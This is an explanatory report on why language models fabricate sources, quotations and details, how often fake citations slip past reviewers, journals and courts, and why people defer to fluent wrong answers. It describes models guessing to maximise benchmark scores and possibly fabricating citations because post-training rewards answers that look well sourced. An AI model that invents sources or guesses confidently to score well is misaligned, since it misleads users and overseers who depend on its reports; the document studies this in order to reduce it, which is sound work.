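# Reducing fabricated content in language model outputs when human checking is weak

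## What is fabrication, and when is human checking weak?

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Their answers are fluent and often right, but some contain made-up material, such as a nonexistent court case or an invented quotation. This is usually called hallucination, a loose term that covers many kinds of error. Fabrication is a narrower term for content that a model presents as fact, quotation or source but that has no basis in the world or in the documents supplied to it.

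In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for the first author's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. Some researchers call this pattern confabulation, which *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes as arbitrary answers that can contradict one another when someone repeats the question.

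Anyone who saw all three dates would suspect something was wrong, but a user normally sees only one. Many common remedies rely on that user to do the final check. The system links its claims to sources or warns that it can make mistakes, and the user is supposed to follow the links or heed the warning. How well these remedies protect users who don't check, or who can't tell a good source from a bad one, depends on the kind of fabrication and on why the checking is weak.

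### Kinds of fabrication

Four kinds come up repeatedly.

- A source that does not exist. When Kalai and his co-authors asked for the title of his doctoral dissertation in May 2025, DeepSeek's answer was "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", Harvard, 2005. There is no such dissertation. He wrote his at Carnegie Mellon, on another topic, in 2001.
- A real source that does not support the claim. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, imagines an article reporting that the US drug regulator, the FDA, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a summary of it which claims that China has started testing a COVID-19 vaccine. The article exists and does not mention the matter.
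- An invented quotation. Cossio's legal examples include fake quotations alongside non-existent cases: words in quotation marks, attributed to a judge who never wrote them.
- An invented detail. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. Claude's answer was a closed-end investment fund, complete with the stock exchange on which it trades. All three answers were wrong, and each was different.

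Some kinds of fabrication are harder to catch than others. A catalogue search will usually reveal that a cited source does not exist. If the source is real, someone has to read and understand it to find out that it does not support the claim. Checking a quotation requires the full text, which may be behind a paywall. Invented details often come without a reference, so the checker has no source to start from.

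A reference with the wrong year may be a slip or an invention, so anyone counting fabrications needs a rule for telling them apart. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, treats such a discrepancy as an ordinary error if the reference still points to the intended work, and as a fabrication if it identifies a different real work. Other rules would change the number of fabrications counted.

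A larger source of confusion is that "wrong" has two meanings. A statement can be false about the world, or it can be unfaithful to a document that the model was supposed to follow. Often it is both. For example, a summary claiming that the FDA rejected the Ebola vaccine misreports both the article and the facts. But a statement can also have only one of these faults. In another of Cossio's examples, the supplied text places the source of the Nile in Central Africa, and the model's answer places it in the mountain ranges of Central Africa. The answer is unfaithful because the text doesn't mention mountains, whether or not the geography is right. Conversely, if the vaccine article gave the wrong approval date, a faithful summary would repeat the mistake.

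Researchers disagree on which meaning to use. One line of mathematical theory, which Kalai began with Santosh Vempala in 2024, has no separate notion of truth. *Innovation* (2026) explains that a "fact" in this framework is anything the underlying collection of documents can contain, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. A reported hallucination rate therefore means little unless the reader knows what the answers were compared with.

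### Why models fabricate

The best-known explanation comes from the two Kalai papers, the second of which appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. Most of their authors worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The explanation has two parts, one for each stage of training.

The first stage, pretraining, fits the model to a huge collection of text. Models seldom get spelling or grammar wrong because these follow patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern. A model trained on obituaries learns that a date comes after "was born on". If it has no record of the person, it can only spread probability over 365 dates, 364 of them wrong. It will still produce a date, because obituaries contain dates.

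Kalai and colleagues make this precise by tying the writing of answers to a simpler task, sorting them. Suppose a model has to label statements as valid or invalid, and half of the test statements are true examples while the other half are random errors. The model's own probabilities can serve as the classifier: it counts a statement as valid if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The theorem then reads

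error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate when sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, which for something like a birthday is far smaller than the number of errors. The term δ measures miscalibration, which is the difference between the share of the model's output above that probability threshold and the share of real text above it. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. So where a model cannot tell true statements from false ones, it must write false ones, even if the training text contains no errors.

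A corollary is that, in a stylized setting of arbitrary facts, the error rate after pretraining should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Capitals of countries appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

Invented references, the fabrications that get people into trouble, fit the theory less well. A published article tends to appear in many places (the author's web page, a CV, other people's bibliographies), so the theory's minimum fabrication rate should be low for references. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this puzzle and answer that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. This is plausible, but they added the explanation afterwards, and the theorem does not predict it.

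Guessing persists after the second stage, post-training, which turns the raw model into an assistant. The papers attribute this to the tests that developers use to compare models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right averages 0.1 points by guessing and zero by saying "I don't know", so it scores best by always guessing. Of the ten popular benchmarks examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know" and one gives partial credit. This scoring affects rankings. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini ranks slightly above GPT-5-mini on accuracy alone. But o4-mini answers nearly everything and gets over three quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer.

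The 2026 paper adds an experiment in which each of four models answered every question twice and withheld the answer if the two versions disagreed. For GPT-5, the share of correct answers fell from 49% to 42%, and the published scores imply that the share of wrong answers fell from 44% to 14%. Most users would accept that trade, but it lowers the model's score on a leaderboard that counts only correct answers. The authors propose stating the scoring rule in the question. If the rule deducts three points for an error, for instance, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% confident. The authors concede that real users rarely state such a threshold.

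None of this proves that test scores cause fabrication in the models people use. The mathematics shows that guessing maximizes the score, but the claim that developers' pursuit of scores makes their products guess is an inference. Naboulsi tested a related idea, that training rewards answers which look well sourced to an evaluator who does not look the sources up. He put 900 questions to twelve openly available model versions, some raw and some post-trained. The rate of fabricated citations was 4.8% in the raw versions and 56.7% in the post-trained ones. Asking explicitly for citations raised fabrication in the post-trained versions, and the change was 47.8 percentage points greater than in the raw versions. A control prompt that asked only for a longer answer did not account for this difference. However, his preregistered prediction that post-training would raise fabrication most where the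 incentive to fabricate was strongest failed. The models may also have simply been obeying the request for sources, and he calls the reward explanation "possibly, but not proven". The study is a single-author preprint on models of modest size, but it gives some reason to suspect that asking a model for its sources can increase fabrication.

Naboulsi's design does not include a change to the reward during training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports such a change, though not for citations. A moderate reward for "I don't know" significantly reduced incorrect answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. This is decent evidence that incentives matter. Training on human ratings may also contribute to fabrication, because raters have been shown to prefer answers that agree with them, as *The System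 Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) points out.

Cossio describes a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that every computable language model must hallucinate. The proof goes through a list of models and builds a set of correct answers that differs from each model's output somewhere. But it allows exactly one correct output per question, so "I don't know" generally counts as a failure. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a short explainer for the 2025 paper, argues that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain. Both claims can be true because, although no model can answer everything correctly, one that answers only what it can look up need not invent anything. Such a model would be much less useful, though.

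### Four ways checking is weak

Language models will keep fabricating content for now, and someone has to catch it. Human checking is weak when the reader lacks expertise, time, access to the source, or a reason to check.

Human checking can be weak because the reader lacks expertise. A patient who reads that two drugs are safe together may be unable to tell whether the claim is odd or to follow the trial report behind it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of how people handle wrong answers from AI systems, cites consumer research in which people who knew less about AI were more receptive to it, partly because it seemed magical to them. Those least able to spot an error may therefore also be the least inclined to look for one, although the review notes that nobody has yet studied receptivity and reliance together.

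Even an expert may lack the time to check an answer. A brief with forty citations, at ten minutes each, takes nearly seven hours to check, which may be longer than it took to write. The source may also be behind a paywall, in a language the reader does not know, or in a database that only the organization can open. Sometimes the answer names no source.

Checking is also weak when people have little motive to do it. People who consult a chatbot are mostly trying to get something done, and the deception research that Blanchard and colleagues draw on finds that people seldom assess whether a statement is true unless something prompts them. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case, the airline's chatbot gave a customer misleading information while the correct information was elsewhere on the same website. The customer could have looked it up but had little reason to suspect that one part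 of the website would contradict another, and the tribunal held the airline responsible. Companies make this problem worse when they promote their assistants as reliable, because they encourage people to treat the output as already checked.

Human checking can be weak because the reader lacks time, access to the source, expertise or motive, and a remedy for one of these problems may do nothing for another. A link to the source saves time and may solve the access problem, but it does not help someone who doesn't know how to read a clinical trial. A warning might give readers some motive to check, but it cannot give them expertise.

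### From doubt to a changed decision

Even a reader with every advantage has to take several steps to prevent a fabrication from doing harm. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between skepticism, verification and reliance. Skepticism is recognizing that an answer may be wrong or needs checking. Verification is checking it against another source, and they separate attempted from successful verification because a person can check and still miss the error. Reliance is whether the answer affects the decision.

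Human checking can fail because the reader never doubts the answer. Invented and correct answers can sound equally fluent and confident, so the text may give no reason for doubt. Checking can also fail when readers have doubts but don't act on them. Liu and colleagues planted plausible misinformation in a model's answers to 77 participants. One habit that distinguished the most over-reliant participants was accepting the misinformation despite hesitating over it.

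An attempt at verification can also fail. Someone who clicks on a reference, finds a real article with the right title and stops there has checked that the source exists, but not that it supports the claim. Attempting verification and succeeding at it seem to benefit from different kinds of help. In the studies that Blanchard and colleagues collect, source links appear to reduce the effort of an attempt, while descriptions of where a system tends to fail improved people's detection of errors. The reviewers describe this difference as suggested and untested.

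Finally, a person can find the error and use the answer anyway, perhaps because the deadline has come or a colleague insists that the system is usually right. Some readers instead reject an answer without checking it, which protects them from fabrications but also means they lose correct answers.

Studies mostly examine reliance, the last step in this chain. Blanchard and colleagues list 18 studies and mark all 18 as examining reliance, six as examining verification and two as examining skepticism. So when a warning or a link does not change people's decisions in an experiment, the results often don't show whether people never doubted the answer, doubted it but did not check it, or checked it badly.

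### The undetected fabrication rate

For judging a remedy, two quantities matter together. Let f be the share of claims that are fabricated, and d the share of those fabrications that somebody or something catches before use. Then

undetected fabrication rate = f × (1 − d)

For a human reader, d depends on whether the reader doubts the fabrication, tries to check it and finds the error, and modest losses at each step compound. If 80% of fabrications arouse doubt, 80% of those doubts lead to a check and 80% of those checks find the error, d is about 51%. The formula doesn't account for readers who find the error but rely on the answer anyway, or for the harm of rejecting sound claims.

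Most remedies aim to reduce f, the fabrication rate, but they may also change d, the rate at which readers detect fabrications. In an example with invented but plausible numbers, a remedy cuts fabrication from 10% to 4% of 1,000 claims, and readers, seeing fewer errors, check less carefully.

| | Before the remedy | After the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Fabricated | 100 (f = 10%) | 40 (f = 4%) |
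| Caught | 70 (d = 70%) | 8 (d = 20%) |
| Undetected | 30 | 32 |

The system is much better, but slightly more fabrications get through. The break-even point in this example is a d of 25%, so the remedy is a net gain if readers still catch more than a quarter of the remaining fabrications.

A remedy that cuts f can backfire only where readers were already catching a large share of fabrications. In the same example, if readers had caught fewer than 60% of the original 100 fabrications, more than 40 would have escaped. The improved system produces only 40 in total, so fewer would escape even if readers stopped checking entirely. Where nobody was checking, every fabrication prevented reduces the number that escape.

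Two things could make d fall. The first is automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output instead of searching and judging for oneself, which may grow as errors become rarer. The second is that if a remedy removes the crude fabrications first, those that remain will be harder to spot, even for a reader who checks as carefully as before. Whether d falls in practice, and by how much, has to be measured, and the answer may differ between remedies.

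## How often do fabrications get past the people meant to catch them?

Outsiders have no way to count most fabrications. Invented references are an exception, because anyone can look up whether a paper or a court ruling exists. Researchers have counted fake references in published scientific papers, where the authors, reviewers and editors had missed them. A lawyer keeps a tally of court cases involving invented references, but it includes a case only after a court has dealt with the problem, so it measures how many were caught rather than how many were missed.

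### Fabricated references in scientific papers

The largest audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host preprints (papers posted before a journal has reviewed them), and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. A program searched for each title in two large indexes of scholarly work and found 95.1% of them. A language model then removed references to non-academic material and repaired badly extracted titles, which left 1.54% unmatched. The last step was a search in Google Scholar.

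Some of the references that still had no match were real works that the indexes don't cover. The unmatched share had been fairly steady until ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so the researchers treated that earlier share as the normal level of clerical and matching error and counted only the excess as fabrications, without trying to classify each reference. By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers social science and law. If the trend held to the end of the year, these collections took in 146,932 non-existent citations in 2025.

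That total is less exact than it looks. The data stop in August, and nearly two thirds of the August figure comes from PubMed Central, where the team examined a 10% sample. The method also attributes to language models the effect of anything else that made references harder to match after 2022. However, the excess was larger in the arXiv subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing, as one would expect if language models were the main cause. The team believes its number is too low because it forgave spelling and formatting errors. The number may also be too low because the team accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it, so a fabrication that several authors had copied would pass.

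Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues used a stricter test on about 2.5 million biomedical papers and published the results in *The Lancet* in May 2026. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), they first checked the identifier attached to a reference, a number that leads to one database record. If that record did not match the reference, they searched for the cited title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. They counted the reference as fabricated only if they could not find the title in any of them, and otherwise treated the mismatch as an error in the identifier.

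One study found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 458 in 2025 and 1 in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The system used to detect them had a precision of 91%, so roughly one in eleven of the references it flagged was not fabricated.

Zhao and colleagues estimate that PubMed Central papers from August 2025 alone contain 8,140 non-existent citations, twice what Topaz's team found in three years of papers from the same archive. Zhao's estimate implies about 1,400 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, more than twenty times the 51 per 10,000 that Topaz's team reports for the end of 2025.

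Much of the gap probably comes from the identifiers. Topaz's team could check only the 97.1 million references, out of 125.6 million, that carried one. A paper that doesn't exist has no identifier, so it entered the audit only if a person or a program had attached another paper's number to it. The audit therefore left out the references where most of the fabrications would probably be. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) also notes that the team estimated precision but not recall, the share of all fabrications that the method finds. One in 277 is best read as a minimum. The estimate of 146,932 could be wrong in either direction but is more likely too low.

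Two smaller audits relied on people to make the final decision. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) covered all 17,842 papers from three major language processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. A program flagged 2,950 papers with at least one cited title it could not match, and the researchers then searched for the flagged works by hand. They called a reference fabricated if they could find no such paper, or if the closest match left at least two of the reference's details, such as the authors and page numbers, unsupported by any reliable source. They confirmed fabricated references in 295 papers, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025, a rise from 0.28% to 2.59% of each year's papers. The true number is higher because the program checked only references that mentioned these conferences or arXiv.

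In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) also checked references in computing education research. They flagged 464 of 113,588 references as suspicious and confirmed 30 fabrications in 14 papers, all published in 2025 or 2026. Many of the suspicious references were ordinary mistakes or legitimate variants, and many others were correct in the paper but garbled in the publisher's database. In the conference audit, likewise, only one in ten flagged papers contained a fabrication. A raw count of unmatched references would have overstated the problem at least tenfold in both fields, which is why Zhao and colleagues needed their baseline.

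The number of fabrications an audit finds also depends on how it defines them. In the teaching audit, only 13 of the 30 fabrications were invented outright. The other 17 joined a real title to authors who had not written the paper. The audit by Zhao and colleagues would have missed all 17, because it checks only whether the title exists. Thirty is a small sample, but if the pattern is common, their count, the largest, leaves out many fabricated references.

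None of these audits can show that a language model wrote a particular fake reference. Paper mills, which sell low-quality or fraudulent manuscripts, also invent references, and an honest author can copy a fake from someone else's bibliography. However, the timing does point to language models. Both large audits found that the sharpest rise began in the middle of 2024, and both manual audits found steep growth since then.

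### What moderators, reviewers and publishers caught

Estimating the share of fabrications caught also requires data on rejected papers. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in these manuscripts did not exist, a much higher rate than in accepted papers. Even so, the researchers estimate that 78.8% of non-existent citations got past moderation, so d, the share caught in the formula for undetected fabrication, was about 21%. Moderators do not audit reference lists, so they caught these fabrications incidentally, by rejecting papers for other faults.

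Journals seem to do no better. The team found the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and 85.3% of the fabricated citations were still there, which puts d near 15%. This somewhat understates what journals catch, because a preprint that every journal rejected has no published version to trace. Fabrication rates were lower in the most influential tenth of journals and higher in the least influential tenth, but in between, a journal's influence made no consistent difference.

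At the time of the audit by Topaz's team, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the papers with fake references, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026). One of the papers had 18 fake references out of 30.

Few papers are like that one. In Topaz's audit, 91% of the affected papers had only one or two fakes, which are harder to notice. If a paper cites 39 works, the median at the language-processing conferences, and one is fake, a reviewer who looks up five at random will find it about 13% of the time. Checking the whole list works much better. Badalova and Mayr (2026) report in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* that the organizers of the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics checked the final versions of accepted papers and found citations to non-existent work in more than 100 that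 reviewers had already approved.

### Fabricated citations in court

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains the main record of such cases in the courts. His database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, plus a few in which it did not confirm that AI was used. Most entries concern fake citations. Some record only a warning rather than a punishment.

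The database held 2,022 cases on 5 September 2026 and 2,184 on 10 October. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded the file and counted 1,492 US entries. People representing themselves accounted for 885 (59%) and lawyers for 587. The pattern is similar in the UK, where *AI Hallucinations and the Discipline of Legal Authority*, by the barrister Matthew Lee, attributed 21 of 38 decisions to people without lawyers and 10 to lawyers. His tracker has since reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases. Nobody knows how many filings each group prepares with AI, so these shares don't show that lawyers are more careful.

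Charlotin thinks growth has plateaued. Yet US courts reportedly dealt with more of these cases in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Comparing the size of his database on different dates can test whether both can be true. The two earliest figures come from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025).

| Period | Size at start and end | Added per day | Equivalent per quarter |
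|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June to 16 December 2025 | 149 to 690 | 2.8 | about 260 |
| 16 December 2025 to 17 May 2026 | 690 to 1,455 | 5.0 | about 460 |
| 17 May to 5 September 2026 | 1,455 to 2,022 | 5.1 | about 465 |
| 5 September to 10 October 2026 | 2,022 to 2,184 | 4.6 | about 420 |

The pace of new cases nearly doubled around the turn of the year, to five a day, and has hardly changed since. At that rate, the first half of 2026 added about 900 cases worldwide, more than the database had collected in total up to mid-December. Even without further growth, 2026 will have more cases than 2025, because 2025 started near zero.

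It is less certain whether the plateau is real. The table goes by the date a case entered the database, which may be long after the decision, and volunteers supply many of the cases. A steady five a day could simply be as fast as Charlotin and his contributors can find and enter them. Vaquill AI counts US cases involving lawyers by year of decision, and lists 207 for 2025 and 361 for 2026 up to October. These totals confirm the higher level but don't show whether cases were still increasing within the year.

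The database counts fakes that were caught, so more entries could also mean that judges have become more alert. *eDiscovery Today* doubts this because nobody has turned up a mass of older cases from 2023 and 2024. But courts rarely have occasion to reread old briefs, so a fake that nobody noticed in 2023 is likely to stay unnoticed. The number of fakes and the attention to them have probably both grown, and the database cannot separate the two.

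### When review fails

Two US cases show how fake citations survive review. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, the citations went through three rounds of AI review but no person checked them, and 14 of the 60 cited cases did not exist. In *Torres Campos v. Munoz*, the opposing lawyer and a judge both missed the fake citations.

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the New York case that made the problem famous, the other side and the court challenged citations that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers stood by them and submitted what they said were copies of the rulings, which ChatGPT had also written. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana case from May 2026 in which a law clerk found fabricated quotations in a lawyer's first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge then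 found seven quotations that the cited rulings did not contain or that the brief had misrepresented, and fined the lawyer $1,000.

In each of these cases, someone treated another AI output as verification. A fake citation can pass even three rounds of AI review if the reviewing model judges citations by how plausible they look. Only a search of a source outside the model, such as a court's records or a legal database, can show that the case exists.

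At two minutes per citation, that search would have taken two hours for the 60 citations in *Flycatcher*, a small effort compared with the loss of a lawyer's credibility. Difficulty does explain some missed checks. Someone without a lawyer may have no access to a legal database, and one of the *Mata* lawyers said that a limited research subscription had made federal cases hard to find. Quotations also take longer to check than case names. But the opposing lawyer in *Torres Campos* had the training and a strong incentive to check, because exposing a fake would have damaged the other side. The most likely explanation is that the citations looked normal and nobody thought to doubt them. If so, making lookups easier for people will do little good unless something also prompts them to look. A program that looks up every citation automatically would avoid this problem.

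### The missing denominator

These counts don't give the rate a risk manager would want, which is how often a brief or paper written with AI contains a fabrication, because nobody knows how many people used AI and checked its work properly. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) called the 719 cases known at the time a drop in the ocean of US litigation. That is true, but most US litigation contains no AI-written citations, or none that anyone has examined, so the comparison doesn't give the rate either.

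The number of undetected fakes in court is also unknown. On 31 March 2026 alone, 17 US decisions noted suspected AI hallucinations. *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions Noting Suspected AI* (2026), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, gives reasons to think that such counts are well below the true number. Many fakes go unnoticed, judges often don't mention the ones they notice, and most US decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings seldom reach the databases that Charlotin and others can search.

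The counts also overrepresent the kind of fabrication that is easiest to find. None of the tests in the scientific audits detect a real source that does not support the claim, and Zhao and colleagues believe that this fault is more common than the one they measured. Court records show some examples of it, because a judge who suspects a brief may read the rulings it cites. Charlotin's entry for *Mata* lists ten invented cases and seven that the lawyers had misrepresented.

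## Why do people accept fluent wrong answers, and does expertise protect them?

The lawyers and judges who missed invented citations knew how to look up a case. Long before chatbots, psychologists studied similar lapses among pilots who followed a wrong computer prompt even though other cockpit instruments gave the correct reading. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka named this tendency automation bias in the 1990s.

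Automation bias leads to errors of commission, such as a doctor prescribing a drug because a chatbot wrongly recommended it, and errors of omission, such as a doctor missing a dangerous interaction because the chatbot didn't mention it. Fabrications mostly cause errors of commission, since the reader acts on something the model stated. Experiments on language models also concentrate on these errors, partly because researchers can easily plant a false statement and count who accepts it.

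Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the older research in 2010. They found the bias in novices and experts and in individuals and teams, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it. Much of that research used simulators, but the problem also occurs with real patients. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of heart tracings that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs.

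Automation bias may depend less on the machine than its name implies. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, gave physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it wrong. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers labeled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made the physicians' diagnoses less accurate under either label.

### Why wrong answers persuade

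People may accept fluent wrong answers because they take fluency as a sign of truth. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this fairly directly in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. They asked 623 people without medical training whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. An image-recognition program gave a verdict, which was right for ten of each person's twelve images. Some people saw only the verdict and the program's confidence in it. Others also saw a heat map of the regions that had influenced the program, a set of similar images, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, an early language model that could interpret images. The table shows the change in people's accuracy, in percentage points, with the program's help.

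| What people saw | When the program was right | When the program was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The written explanation made the program more persuasive whether it was right or wrong. But a wrong verdict with no explanation still led to a loss of 14.6 points, more than two thirds of the loss when the program also explained its verdict. Fluency seems to strengthen people's existing tendency to defer.

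The explanations applied real criteria for melanoma, such as an irregular border, to moles that met them only partly. They rarely included invented features. Xu and colleagues suggest that reading about an irregular border may lead someone to see one in an ambiguous image. They also acknowledge that their prompt may have given GPT-4V a confident tone, so more tentative explanations might have misled readers less.

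People also accept answers because checking them takes effort. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites evidence that people defer more to a system when its output is harder to verify. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded how people behave on screen when they put little effort into using a model. Participants used GPT-4 to rank survival equipment, summarize a scientific article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers planted 11 errors in the summary and 20 in the travel advice.

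In the trip-planning task, the people who relied most on the model copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often taking whole paragraphs, and hardly edited what they pasted. Those who relied on it least pasted one to three times and sometimes revised the text. They also tended to read the task carefully before turning to the model, and several reported starting with a rough idea of their own answer. Heavy users who hesitated could get only false reassurance from follow-up questions, because the model was instructed to justify its errors.

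These patterns are correlations, so copying may make people less careful, or people who already trust the model may copy more. Each pattern appeared in only one or two of the three tasks, and participants had 15 minutes per task, which would have discouraged anyone from checking.

People may also check less when someone or something else seems to share responsibility for the result. In a 2000 experiment with a simulated flight task, Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick found that participants who were told they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors. Accountability therefore helps, but this doesn't prove that people feel less responsible when a computer is involved. Xu's and Liu's participants each worked alone, so their studies don't cover offices where a drafter and a supervisor each assume that the other has checked.

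People are worse at finding things that are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2005 that people searching images for a target missed it 7% of the time when half the images contained one, and 30% of the time when only 1% did. The number of missed targets still fell, from 35 to 3 in every 1,000 images, because there were far fewer to miss. If fabrications follow the same pattern, making them rarer would lower the share that readers catch but also reduce the number that escape. Detection might fall much further among ordinary readers, because Wolfe's participants knew they were looking for a target, while most people reading a chatbot's answer aren't looking for fabrications.

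### What planted errors do to doctors and students

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and his colleagues describe a trial they ran with qualified doctors in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course on language models that included how to evaluate the models' output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional resources. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Three physicians then scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing who had received which version.

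Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%, a raw difference of 11.6 percentage points and an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the leading diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points. The scoring scheme on MedPath, a site that lists clinical trials, gives half marks for a reasonable alternative, so these scores are not the percentages of cases that the doctors got right.

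The averages understate the effect of a single error because half of the flawed group's recommendations were sound. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound recommendations, the flawed group scored about 23 points lower on the other three. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among doctors who read a flawed recommendation was probably even larger.

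However, every doctor in Qazi's trial could consult ChatGPT, so the trial compares bad advice with good advice and can't show whether bad advice is worse than none. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) included a group without advice in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*. They gave 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam to 111 medical students who had not yet begun their major clinical rotations. One third of the students saw no explanation, one third saw a correct AI-generated one, and one third saw a misleading one that often drew a false conclusion from accurate premises.

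In *Study*, a news report on the trial, Solan (2026) reports that students' accuracy was 21% with no explanation, 23% with a correct one and 9% with a misleading one. In the misleading group, 70% of the wrong answers were the option that the explanation promoted, compared with 25% in the group without explanations. These figures imply that students chose the promoted wrong option about 64% of the time after reading the misleading explanation and about 20% without it.

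That is a large effect, but the result for correct explanations is puzzling. If students trusted the explanations enough to follow the wrong ones, they should have followed the right ones too, as Xu's lay participants did, yet correct explanations left them at 23%. Perhaps the correct explanations were less explicit about which option they favored, or the misleading ones were unusually well made. The baseline is also very low. Guessing would give 20% on questions with five options, so most students probably knew too little to check any explanation. The trial is good evidence that a persuasive error can mislead someone who doesn't know the answer, but weaker evidence for the researchers' broader conclusion that AI falsehoods harm these students more than correct guidance helps them.

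### What expertise changes

Testing whether expertise protects people requires showing experts and novices the same errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes such a study by Dratsch and colleagues. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

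| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong | Fall, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

Experience reduced the damage by more than a third, but only among very experienced radiologists, and even they got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The radiologists were also deferring to a rating alone, with no fluent argument to support it.

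In Xu's study, 153 primary care physicians had to name the skin condition in a photograph themselves instead of choosing between two options. Their accuracy hardly changed when the program was wrong, whatever explanation came with it. This seems more reassuring, but without AI, their first diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases, which left their accuracy much less room to fall than the radiologists' had. A physician who swapped one wrong diagnosis for the program's wrong diagnosis would look resilient in the results, because accuracy would stay the same.

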